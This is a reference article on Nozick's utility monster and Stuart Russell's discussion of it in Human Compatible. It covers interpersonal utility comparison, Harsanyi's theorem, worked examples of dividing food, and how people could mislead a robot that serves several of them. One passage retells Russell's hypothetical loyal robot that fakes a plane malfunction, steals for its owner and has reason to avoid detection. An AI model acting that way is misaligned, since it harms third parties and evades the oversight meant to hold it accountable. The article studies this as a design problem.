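# Nozick's utility monster in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

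## Adding up people's utility, and Nozick's objection of 1974

The utility monster is an imaginary being that gains far more from resources than other people lose by giving them up. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. If such a being existed, Nozick argued, the theory would require everyone else to give up everything for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to serve many people at once, and adding up those people's interests is one plausible way to do it. He therefore discusses the monster in *Human Compatible* (2019, pp. 222–224), a book about keeping advanced AI under human control.

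### Utility, the sum and the problem of units

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, judged by that person's own feelings or preferences. Under the utilitarian sum, the best action is the one that gives the largest total of everyone's utilities. Suppose a village of two people can afford either a swimming pool or a library. The pool is worth 5 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the library is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Bob. The pool is the better choice under this rule because its total is 6 and the library's is 5. Historians usually credit the rule to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, though Russell finds an explicit version in the work of the Chinese philosopher Mozi, who was active at the end of the fifth century BCE (p. 219).

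Adding Ann's and Bob's numbers makes sense only if they are in the same unit. If Ann's unit of feeling is half the size of Bob's, halving her numbers puts them in his unit, and the library then wins by 4 to 3.5. A person's utility scale is the size of their unit compared with other people's. An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and adding up people's utility requires such judgements.

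In *The Theory of Political Economy*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons (1871) saw no way to compare one person's feelings with another's. One mind might, for all anyone knows, be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If the ratio were the same for every pleasure and pain, nobody could ever discover the difference, because a person's choices depend only on the relative strength of that person's own feelings. Jevons concluded that there was "no common denominator of feeling". He did not think economics needed one, since each buyer and seller acts on motives inside a single mind. Yet he also accepted the utilitarian theory of morals, which makes the happiness of mankind the test of right and wrong. He left the question of how a person should use wealth for the good of others to a "higher calculus", and it is hard to see how that calculus could work without the comparisons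 he had ruled out.

Later economists went further. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) traces the change through Lionel Robbins, who denied in 1932 that comparisons of well-being had any scientific status, and J. R. Hicks, who in 1934 rebuilt the theory of value on rankings of preferences instead of measurable quantities of utility. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory (the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision), wrote that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", a line that Russell quotes (p. 223). Arrow's claim is stronger than that of Jevons, who allowed that one mind might really feel a thousand times more than another and said only that we could never find out.

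In ordinary life, people act as if both were wrong. Levy and Peart note that the economist Philip Wicksteed shared Jevons's scepticism about comparing people's utility scientifically, yet the people in Wicksteed's own models compare one another's needs without difficulty. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng argues that economists can derive demand curves, or identify when nobody can gain without someone else losing, without comparing people's utility, but that they should make such comparisons when addressing equality and distribution.

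### Harsanyi's theorem

For a long time utilitarians had no real argument for adding people's interests rather than combining them in some other way. John Harsanyi supplied one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem is about prospects, which are options with uncertain outcomes, and it has three conditions.

Harsanyi's first condition is that each person ranks prospects in line with expected utility theory. The theory's axioms are that a person can rank any two prospects, the rankings never run in a circle, mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change which is better, and a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset by something else. Anyone who ranks this way behaves as if maximising the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The second condition is that the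 moral ranking, made on behalf of the whole group, obeys the same axioms. The third, the Pareto condition, is that if every member of the group is indifferent between two prospects, the moral ranking treats them as equally good. Russell adds a fourth condition, which Harsanyi left unstated, that everyone holds the same beliefs about how the world will turn out (pp. 220–221).

From these conditions it follows that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

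W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with an example that uses fruit and a coin. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0 on each person's scale. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, a number between 0 and 1, if she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is found in the same way. On the moral scale, bananas for both count as 1 and coconuts for both as 0. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has moral value *w*, and a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob has moral value *v*. By the Pareto condition, an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth *aw*, because Ann is indifferent between the apple and her gamble and Bob gets a coconut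 either way. Similarly, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth *sv*.

The next step compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and the moral ranking must rate the tosses equally. The first toss is worth half of whatever "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth. The second is worth half of *aw* + *sv*. So apple and strawberry together are worth *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum. A reader who cares about equality may object to rating the tosses equally, because in the first one Ann and Bob always do well or badly together, while in the second one of them always loses out. Some philosophers reject the Pareto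 condition for risky prospects.

The proof does not determine the weights. The same reasoning makes *w* and *v* add up to 1, but they could be 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. Choosing between them means judging whether getting a banana instead of a coconut does more for Ann or for Bob, which is an interpersonal comparison. Harsanyi argued that an impersonal judge should weight everyone equally, but "equally" has a definite meaning only once the scales share a unit. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 100 and dividing her weight by 100 leaves every moral ranking unchanged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection to the theorem, which is that numbers derived from gambles may not measure well-being at all.

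### Separate persons, animals and the monster

Even if people's utilities can be compared and measured in the same units, Nozick thinks adding them up gives the wrong answer. His reason comes from the overall argument of his 1974 book.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* defends a minimal state, which protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract and does nothing else. Nozick bases this defence on what he calls moral side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would result. A person may sensibly accept some pain now for a greater benefit later, but Nozick denies that a society may similarly impose losses on some members so that others gain more: "There is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" (p. 33). He argues that a society is not a being with a good of its own. There are only different people, each with one life, and someone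 who loses so that others may gain receives nothing in return.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* makes a fair criticism of this step. A utilitarian need not believe in a social super-being. They can start from the idea that it is rational to keep total losses as low as possible, and treat prudence within one life as the special case where only one person is involved. The disagreement is over whether gains in one life can ever outweigh losses in another, and pointing out that people are separate does not settle it.

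The monster appears a few pages later, in a discussion of animals (pp. 35–42). Nozick wants to see whether people are right to recognise few limits, or none, on what they may do to animals. He asks whether it would be all right to snap your fingers to music if you knew that, by a strange causal connection, the snap would kill 10,000 contented cows. He thinks animals count for something, and concludes that the extra benefits Americans get from eating them do not justify doing so. He then considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, people may sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit is greater than the animal's loss, but may not sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, warns against taking this position for Nozick's own, because Nozick calls it "too minimal" as he introduces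 it and soon rejects it.

Nozick imagines utility monsters, beings who get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others" than the others lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require, unacceptably in his view, "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". A being is a utility monster because it gains far more from each further thing it takes than the previous owner loses, not merely because it is very happy.

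In the next sentence, Nozick reverses the case and supposes that people are "utility devourers" of animals, always gaining more from a sacrifice than the animal loses. The mixed position would then allow people to sacrifice animals almost without limit. He finds that this makes animals "too subordinate to persons", and concludes that adding up utility is inadequate even for animals. He is a little less strict about people than his principle sounds, conceding that the constraint may not feel absolute when breaking it would save others from excruciating suffering. But he rejects the utilitarian's permission to hurt one person whenever that spares another a slightly greater hurt.

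### Sharing food with a monster

Diminishing returns give a defender of the sum little help against the monster. A tenth meal does less good than a first, so at some point food should do more for the hungry than for a monster that has already eaten. The following example, which is this reference's own and not Nozick's, shows why this helps so little.

Ten people share 100 units of food. Nine of them get utility √x from x units, so four times the food brings only twice the utility. The tenth, the monster, gets 100√x. Its returns diminish in the same way, but it gets 100 times as much utility as the others from the same amount of food.

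For a person with scale k and x units of food, a little more food adds utility at the rate k/(2√x). If that rate is higher for one person than for another, moving a little food to the first raises the total utility. The total is therefore highest when the rate is the same for everyone, which makes √x proportional to k, and x proportional to k². Since k² is 100² = 10,000 for the monster and 1 for each of the nine others, the monster gets 10,000/10,009 of the food, or about 99.9 units.

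| Tenth person's scale | Tenth person's food | Food for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 0.01 |

With a scale of 100, equal shares give a total utility of about 345, and the division in the last row gives about 1,000, but the utility of each of the other nine people falls from 3.2 to 0.1. The middle of the table is perhaps more worrying than the bottom, since someone who feels everything only three times as strongly as other people still gets half the food. Steeper diminishing returns make the division less unequal but don't make it equal. If utility grew with the logarithm of food, shares would be proportional to the scale itself, and a person with a scale of 100 would get about 92 units.

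Jevons's problem also applies here. Someone with utility 100√x makes the same choices among gambles as someone with utility √x, so we could not tell from the tenth person's choices which row of the table is right. Giving the monster a weight of one hundredth in Harsanyi's formula would bring it back to an equal share, and the theorem allows that weight but does not require it.

### Parfit's reply

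The best-known answer to Nozick is that nobody can really imagine the monster. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers a world in which the monster gets all the resources beyond starvation rations for everyone else (pp. 388–389). Billions of people would be wretched, and a small fraction of the monster's wealth would relieve them. For total utility to be higher under this arrangement, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as any life we know. Parfit compares the gap to the one between a human life at its best and the life of a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. He calls the monster a "deep impossibility", one that would require a major change in the laws of nature, including human nature. He also suggests that if we could picture such a god-like being, our belief in our right to equality with it might begin to waver.

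In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that this reply has some force, but that even a deeply impossible case may be "a partial test" of a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, an essay reprinted in 2004, he says more bluntly that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot even imagine, so the monster is not a good objection. The more cautious version seems better. Parfit reaches his factor of millions because billions of people are losing. With nine losers, as in the food example, a factor of three is enough to move half the food, and that is not hard to imagine. The reply also doesn't answer the case of the animals in Nozick's passage, where the devourers are ordinary people.

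Parfit did not mean it as a defence of the sum either. In both texts he goes straight on to describe a population so enormous that its total happiness is the greatest possible, although each life in it is barely worth living. He calls this population "another Utility Monster". Its advantage comes from the number of lives instead of the quality of one. Parfit thinks we can imagine it perfectly well, and in the later essay he describes its members as never suffering and having nothing but muzak and potatoes.

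## What Russell says about the utility monster in 2019

Russell comes to the utility monster through an engineering problem. In *Human Compatible* he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from what people do (p. 173). He uses "preference" to cover everything a person might care about. If you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead, you prefer the life you would choose. He models this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The simplest version has one person, Harriet, and one robot, Robbie, and Chapter 9 extends it to include everyone else.

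### From a loyal machine to the sum

The easiest way for Robbie to deal with other people is to ignore them and serve only Harriet. Russell shows the result in a short dialogue (p. 215). Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and has a meeting with the secretary-general half an hour after the dinner starts, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane with a computer malfunction. A robot serving a considerate Harriet's preferences would not do this, because she would not want it. But if Harriet cares nothing for others, she has no objection, and Robbie might go on to steal from online bank accounts for her.

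Russell does not think the law can fix this. If Harriet is liable for whatever Robbie does, Robbie's only reason to behave is that he might be caught, so he has a reason to avoid detection (p. 216). Much of what a loyal robot would do is legal anyway, such as pushing into the queue at the supermarket, or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream does not melt. People mostly leave such loopholes alone, either because they have a sense of right and wrong or because they never find them. Russell expects machines to find so many that societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day. The machine therefore has to take other people's preferences into account as well as its owner's (p. 217).

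He then turns to consequentialism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best expected consequences. He argues that people build machines to bring about consequences, so they should want machines that bring about the consequences they prefer. When a choice affects several people, he finds the utilitarian method of adding up their utilities plausible, with everyone's preferences weighted equally (p. 219). He follows a later paper by Harsanyi, from 1977, in which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person (p. 220). This is preference utilitarianism, the view that we should sum the satisfaction of people's own preferences. It suits Russell because it implies that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to want.

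Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum, and Russell reports that the weights need not stay equal. Suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Both will agree to let the weather decide, because each expects to get their way (p. 221). In general, when people start with different beliefs, the weights have to shift over time towards those whose beliefs prove accurate.

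### Lollipops, pinpricks and the monster

Before Robbie can add Alice's utility to Bob's, he has to address Jevons's and Arrow's doubts about comparing the two. Russell quotes both men and adds an example (p. 223). Alice may value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or she may value them at −1,000 and +1,000. In both cases she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choice doesn't show how strongly she feels. She could even be a humanoid automaton that behaves the same way but feels nothing.

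Russell's version of the utility monster is a person whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than other people's, and who could therefore claim every additional unit of resources and even what others already have. Russell grants that this outcome seems obviously undesirable, and places the difficulty "in how we measure the desirability of consequences".

The utility monster in the passage is a person making a claim on resources. Russell doesn't describe an AI giving in to it, though readers may naturally infer that danger from a book about machines that maximise. He had come closer to describing it a year earlier in a first-person article for Science Focus, *How to make AI that works, for us*, which announced his November 2018 talk at Westminster Abbey. The article presents the monster as a loophole in utilitarianism and adds that, even if there are no real monsters, people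 may pretend to be monsters to get a larger share. Russell left this last point out of pp. 222–224 of the book.

### Russell's four replies and his verdict

Russell thinks it "probably won't do" to reply that the monster is merely theoretical because no such people exist. He says that all humans are, in a sense, utility monsters relative to rats and bacteria, and that this is why public policy pays little attention to what rats and bacteria prefer (p. 223). If we already accept that different species have different utility scales, different people may have different scales too.

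This comparison between rats and people is poor evidence that two people's scales differ, because a rat's brain is very unlike a person's. In Russell's own scheme, rats also count for little whatever their scale, because the machine serves humans and considers animals only as far as humans care about them (pp. 173–175). Nozick had used almost the same comparison to argue against the sum, but Russell takes the low standing of rats for granted and uses it to make unequal scales seem ordinary.

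Another response is to say "Tough luck!" and treat everyone as having the same scale, whether or not they do (p. 224). In note 17 Russell suggests doing this by giving immediate death a utility of 0 and a maximally happy life a utility of 1 for everyone (p. 318). This is a version of the 0–1 rule, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. In the earlier food example, the rule sets having no food at 0 and having all of it at 1 for everyone, including the tenth person, so the factor of 100 cancels out and each person gets 10 units. But if the tenth person really does feel 100 times as much, the machine ignores the difference. Somebody also has to decide beforehand whom the rule covers. Russell says elsewhere that giving every living animal equal weight would be "catastrophic", since Antarctic krill alone outnumber people fifty thousand to one (p. 314).

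His other two suggestions are ways of finding out what the scales are. Scientists can now measure things that Jevons could not, such as dopamine levels and the electrical activity of neurons involved in pleasure and pain. If Alice's and Bob's brains respond to a lollipop in much the same way, and they smile and smack their lips in much the same way too, Russell finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a thousand or a million times more. One could also use a common measure such as time, which everyone has in roughly equal amounts. Alice and Bob would each compare the lollipop with five more minutes in an airport departure lounge, and their answers would show how their scales compare, provided that waiting is about equally bad for both.

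Russell concludes that he is "far less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow" (p. 224). He suspects that comparing people's utilities is meaningful and that their scales may differ, "but typically not by very large factors". A machine can start with fairly broad beliefs about people's scales and learn more about each person by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience. This is a more careful version of the reply he began by rejecting. It allows that utility monsters are possible but implies that there are probably no large ones among human beings.

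### Measuring utility and adding it up

Earlier in the chapter, Russell calls it "incoherent" to object to consequentialism because it would have undesirable consequences (p. 218). If following the theory leads to something terrible, he says, then someone has misapplied it. This reply doesn't work against the utility monster. Starving nine people is terrible, but the machine that does it has applied the theory correctly, because by the utilitarian sum the starvation is part of the best available outcome. Russell acknowledges this, writing that consequentialism by itself "cannot come to the rescue" (p. 223).

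The two pages are consistent if p. 218 defends only the idea that consequences determine what is right. The monster is then an objection to scoring consequences by adding up utilities. A consequentialist could accept the objection and score consequences differently, such as by giving extra weight to the worst off. That would not satisfy Nozick, who thinks there are things we may not do to people however good the result.

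Russell does not take this way out, because he treats the problem as one of measuring each person's utility. Yet the objection, as he reports it, is that summing utilities would be a bad idea "even if interpersonal comparisons of utility could be made" (p. 223), so better measurement can't answer it. If neuroscientists found someone whose scale really was 100 times other people's, their finding would strengthen the monster's claim. Only Russell's guess that human scales are similar bears on Nozick's objection, since in that case the situation rarely arises. On a related puzzle, Parfit's enormous population of lives barely worth living, Russell suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms" (p. 225), but he does not ask whether an axiom might also be missing, or wrong, in the case of the monster.

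Russell's remarks about rights don't help much against the monster either. He points out that humans have rights that can limit their duty to help others, while machines have none (p. 214). This affects what we may ask of Robbie, but the people who go hungry for the monster are human. He also argues that no utilitarian would allow surgeons to take one person's organs to save five, because everyone would then live in fear (p. 219). Such fear would also count against feeding the monster, but the monster's gain would outweigh it if its utility scale were large enough.

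Russell also defines the monster by its pleasures and pains, but Robbie adds up preferences, which don't always match them. A stoic may feel intense pain and care little about avoiding it, and a zealot may desperately want something that will bring no one pleasure. Russell writes that if a preference had no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice, it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists (p. 177). Alice makes the same choices whether her lollipop is worth 1 or 1,000, so by that test the difference looks meaningless too. This is close to Arrow's position, not Russell's own on p. 224. Russell could reply that a person's scale is a fact about their feelings, which a brain scan might reveal, and not a further preference. But then Robbie would have to weigh people by how they feel as well as by what they choose.

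Russell's guess about the size of the differences may well be right, but it could still leave a serious problem. He gives no figure for "very large", but he has just discussed factors of a thousand and a million, so his guess presumably allows a factor of two or even ten. In the food example, even a factor of two gives one person about 31 units and each other person 7.7.

Uncertainty can make this better or worse. A machine that maximises the expected total acts on the average of the scales it considers possible for each person. If it has the same broad beliefs about all ten people, they get equal shares. But suppose it assigns a 1 per cent chance to the tenth person having a scale of 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance to a scale of 1. The average is about 11, so the tenth person gets 93 units of food, despite almost certainly being no different from anyone else.

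### Sadism, affection and dislike of inequality

Russell treats the monster quite differently from a sadist, though the two are easily confused. He writes Alice's utility as her own well-being plus a caring factor times Bob's well-being (p. 228). If the factor is zero, Alice is selfish. If it is negative, she gains from Bob's loss itself, which Russell calls negative altruism. With a factor of −2, Alice gains 2 whenever Bob's well-being falls by 1, so adding their utilities would favour hurting Bob. Harsanyi held that such preferences should not count, and Russell agrees that designers may put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" here (p. 229).

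Discounting cruelty would not solve the problem of the utility monster, because the monster wants food for itself, takes no pleasure in others' hunger, and may even feel sorry for them. In slides from a talk he gave in early 2019, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell lists utility monsters under the problem of one robot serving many humans. He proposes to "zero out" negative altruism under a separate heading, on realistic humans.

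Affection can make someone a mild utility monster even if nobody has unusual feelings. When Robbie adds up utilities that include caring, each person's well-being counts once for that person and again, in part, for everyone who cares about them. Suppose that in the food example, each of the other nine people cares about the tenth with a factor of 2/9, and nobody cares about anyone else. The tenth person's well-being then counts three times, which is enough to get them half the food. Russell notices the two-person version, in which kind Bob ends up with less than selfish Alice. He replies that Bob would be at peace with this, and suggests that anyone who finds it unrealistic imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter (p. 229).

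People may also care about how fairly things are shared, and Russell allows this to count in note 28 (p. 319). Some people would accept a smaller total to avoid severe inequality, and a machine that serves preferences would take that into account. To see how much this matters in the food example, suppose that each of the nine loses 0.1 of utility for every unit by which the tenth person's food exceeds their own. That is a strong dislike of inequality, since at equal shares one more unit of food for oneself adds only about 0.16.

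| Tenth person's scale | Tenth person's food, no dislike of inequality | Tenth person's food, with dislike of inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

In this version, shares stay equal until the tenth person's scale is a little over 7. Note 28 therefore helps most within the range of scales Russell expects humans to have, and hardly helps against Nozick's monster.

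Even this help is uncertain because of how Russell treats envy. He models envy as unhappiness at the difference between another person's well-being and one's own, and shows that it works mathematically like sadism (pp. 230–231). The nine people's dislike of the tenth person's larger share has nearly the same form, so if Robbie discounts envy, he may discount their objection too. Russell considers giving envy little or no weight but does not settle on it, because envy is common and hard to separate from other attitudes. One possible test for envy is whether someone also minds inequality between two strangers.

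A few pages earlier, Russell departs from weighting everyone equally for a commercial reason. Harriet comes home starving, and her robot, Robbie, says he is leaving to help people in Somalia who need him more (p. 226). Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell suggests that Robbie should owe Harriet some loyalty, perhaps related to what she paid. If an owner's weight rose with the price, rich owners would get some of the advantage that the monster gets from intense feelings.

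### Russell's statements since the book

Russell has continued to treat these questions as unsolved. In a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he called acting on behalf of more than one person a "fundamental question" that machines will face. *If We Succeed* (2022) lists this question among the open research problems, along with the preferences of evil individuals and the comparison of preferences between people. Another of his essays, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, cites Nozick specifically on interpersonal comparison, so Russell still treats the monster as a measurement problem.

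Russell also continued to defend adding up people's utilities. In 2024 Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, argued that no single set of values suits all peoples. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell replied that a "simple utilitarian AI", which maximises the sum of utilities for all of humanity, would respect this variety. Actions that affected only Chinese people or only Americans would reflect the values of the people affected. If an action affected both groups and they disagreed, trade-offs would be necessary whoever made the decision.

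In the same reply, Russell wrote that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins every time, and that this "puts an upper bound on the weight" such beliefs can have. This bound does not fit the plain sum, under which a strong enough belief would outweigh your right to life. Discounting sadism does not explain the bound either, since the believer may take no pleasure in the death. A general limit on how much one person's utility can count would stop the monster, but Russell did not extend his remark that far.

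By February 2025 Russell was questioning how other researchers use utilitarian ideas. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that he told an Oxford audience that many of them make utilitarian assumptions without saying so. He left open whether a system should serve its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted combination. In September 2026, in a podcast remark quoted in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Stuart Russell*, he described a future in which people use AI only as certain kinds of "power tools" and "we're not handing over the management of our civilization". Such machines would less often have to divide resources among millions of people. But the remark is about how much to hand over to machines, and it does not retract what Russell wrote about the sum.

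## Can a machine learn how strongly each person feels?

Russell expects machines to learn people's utility scales by observing them, but ordinary choices can't reveal a scale, as the example of Alice's lollipops and pinpricks showed. Mistakes seem to be more promising evidence. People sometimes pick the option they like less, and someone who cares more about an outcome has more reason to choose correctly.

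### What mistakes reveal

In a common model of an inconsistent person, the probability that they choose an option is proportional to exp(βsu), where u is the option's utility before scaling, s is the person's utility scale, and β is their consistency. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is very high, they almost always choose what they like best. Russell describes a similar model in note 16 of *Human Compatible*, where larger errors by Harriet are exponentially rarer (p. 317).

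If two options are one unit of u apart, the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + e^(−βs)). This is 73 per cent when βs is 1 and 88 per cent when βs is 2. Someone who picks the better option 88 per cent of the time may therefore feel twice as strongly as someone who does so 73 per cent of the time, or may make fewer mistakes. Watching more choices doesn't show which is true, because β and s always appear in the model as a product.

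Robbie could assume that everyone is equally consistent and attribute the whole difference in their choices to strength of feeling. In the food example, the steadier chooser would then get about 31 units instead of 10. Children, tired people and anyone who found the options confusing would go short of food because they choose less consistently.

Russell's suggestion of a common currency has a similar problem. If Alice will wait five minutes for a lollipop and Bob will wait ten, Bob may like lollipops twice as much, or he may mind waiting half as much. Money is a worse measure than time, because a rich person can offer more than a poor person for something they want less.

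### Starting from broad beliefs

Russell's machine would start with broad beliefs about people's scales and then narrow them (p. 224). Suppose Robbie thinks each of the ten people has a 99 per cent chance of a scale of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of a scale of 1,000. Each person then has the same expected weight, 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so everyone gets 10 units of food.

Now Bob groans with hunger. Robbie believes that a person with a scale of 1,000 is twice as likely to groan as anyone else, so the chance that Bob has that scale rises to 1.98 per cent, and his expected weight to 20.78. His food goes up from 10 units to 28, although Robbie is still 98 per cent sure that Bob is no different from the others.

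A lower ceiling would prevent most of this. If the largest scale Robbie considers possible is 10 instead of 1,000, the same groan raises Bob's food to only 11.5 units. But the other nine people's protection then depends on a ceiling that Robbie has to choose before he has learned anything about them.

The answer also depends on the unit in which Robbie takes the average. In the earlier case, only Bob has a 1 per cent chance of a scale 1,000 times everyone else's. If Robbie averages in the others' unit, Bob gets 93 units of food, as before. In Bob's unit, his scale is 1 and theirs is either 1 or one thousandth, which averages about 0.99, so Bob gets 10.2 units of food. Robbie's beliefs are the same in both calculations. This is a form of the two-envelopes problem, a well-known puzzle in probability, and to settle it Robbie would need a unit that isn't tied to any one person. Jevons complained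 that no such unit exists. Russell does not say which unit his machine should use.

### The gain from exaggerating

Bob has a good reason to groan if one groan can nearly triple his food. Russell warned in his Science Focus article that people might pretend to be utility monsters, and he later co-wrote two papers on a version of this problem. Both study multi-principal assistance games, in which one robot serves several people who each know their own preferences and care about their own results.

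The later paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020), considers a robot that watches each person perform a task, infers what they want, and then acts to maximise everyone's total utility. It applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. The theorem implies that if each person has a best way to behave whatever the others do, the robot's procedure must limit it to two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds. Any other procedure sometimes rewards people for misleading the robot.

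People can also easily work out how to mislead the robot. One standard learning method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of everyone's demonstrations. Suppose Ann wants the robot to garden for 6 hours a day, and Bob demonstrates 2 hours. If Ann honestly demonstrates 6 hours, the robot will garden for 4. If she demonstrates 10, it will garden for the 6 she wants. Fickinger and colleagues give a general procedure for finding such a misleading demonstration, and in their simulation a computer finds it very quickly.

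The earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020), reports a test with two simulated people on a grid of 30 squares. The second person valued one feature of the squares at 0.9, another at 1 and a third at 0. This person did best by being honest when the first person cared only about the feature valued at 0.9, but did better by taking a misleading route when the first person cared only about the third feature. So the robot can't correct for exaggeration by a fixed amount, because how much a person gains from exaggerating depends on what the others want.

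The remedy in both papers is to learn from actions that have real consequences for the person performing them. Suppose three people vote on three options, the most popular option wins, and a random draw settles ties. Ann values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth one third to her on average. She gains by lying, because a vote for her second choice makes it win and gives her 0.4. But if each voter also receives the option they vote for once, honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying gives her only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For votes of this kind, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that real consequences reduce the share of possible preferences that might make lying worthwhile from one third to one ninth.

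How well this works depends on how much the demonstration matters to people compared with what the robot does afterwards. In the December simulation, the second person became honest only when the demonstration counted more than 100 times as much as the robot's action. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues note that demonstrations matter less the more often the robot acts afterwards. The owners of a household robot that learns for a week and then works for ten years would have plenty of reason to mislead it.

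Honest demonstrations don't reveal anyone's scale either. A person chooses the demonstration that gives the best combination of the utility they get from it directly and the utility they expect from the robot later. Multiplying all their utilities by 1,000 multiplies both parts by 1,000, so they choose the same demonstration.

Even apart from scale, the robot may learn too little from honest people's choices. If Ann values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the largest total, but neither of them will choose it. In both papers the robot avoids this problem by rewarding a person for each option only once, so that the person works down their list and reveals a full ranking. To turn the rankings into numbers the robot can add up, the July paper assumes that each person's utilities over all the options sum to 1, which fixes everyone's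 scale.

### Giving everyone the same scale

The 0–1 rule, which Russell suggests in note 17, also fixes scales by assumption. It subtracts the utility of a person's worst outcome from all their utilities, then divides by the difference in utility between their best and worst outcomes. In the food example, the monster's utility runs from 0 to 1,000 and everyone else's from 0 to 10. After rescaling, all ten people have the same utility function, √x/10, so they get equal shares, as before.

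The rule fails when somebody wants one thing far more than anything else. Dana enjoys food exactly as other people do, but she also longs to go to the Moon, which would be worth 90 to her. Her utility runs from 0 to 100, while everyone else's runs from 0 to 10, so after rescaling her food counts only a tenth as much as theirs. She gets 0.1 units of food while each of the others gets 11.1, even though nobody has offered her a trip to the Moon.

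If Dana had all the food, she would still reach only 0.1 on her rescaled range, while anyone else with all the food would reach 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes comparing how well two people's preferences are satisfied from comparing how well off they are, according to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an online summary of his essay of that name. This distinction helps explain what has gone wrong. Dana's strongest preference, to go to the Moon, is unsatisfied, but if she is well fed, she is not badly off.

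The opposite mistake happens with people who care little about anything. If Eve's best and worst outcomes are nearly the same to her, the rule stretches the small difference to fill the whole range. Her mild preference between two curtain colours could then outweigh another person's serious need.

The rule also makes the result depend on which outcomes are considered. In the earlier village example, Ann prefers a swimming pool and Bob a library. With only these two options, each person gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so the vote is a tie. Then someone proposes a rubbish tip, which Ann would hate but Bob would like at least as much as the pool.

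| Option | Ann's utility | Ann, rescaled | Bob's utility | Bob, rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Library | 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Tip | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The library wins, although nobody wants the tip and nobody has changed their mind about the other two options. Ann dislikes the tip so much that the difference between the pool and the library is only 0.3 of her range. Bob could have proposed the tip for this reason. Ann could then restore the tie by claiming that the library would be just as bad as the tip. The rule stops people from exaggerating their whole scale, but they can still exaggerate how bad one option is compared with the others.

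Russell's version avoids the trouble with the tip, because its fixed points are immediate death and a maximally happy life, whatever options are available. But someone who would much rather die than be tortured gives torture a utility below 0, and nothing in note 17 limits how far below. A person who dreads pain enough could therefore still be a utility monster. People also differ in how much they mind dying. For a believer who expects heaven, the distance between death and a happy life may be small, and the rule would then magnify all that person's other wishes.

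### Evidence from the brain

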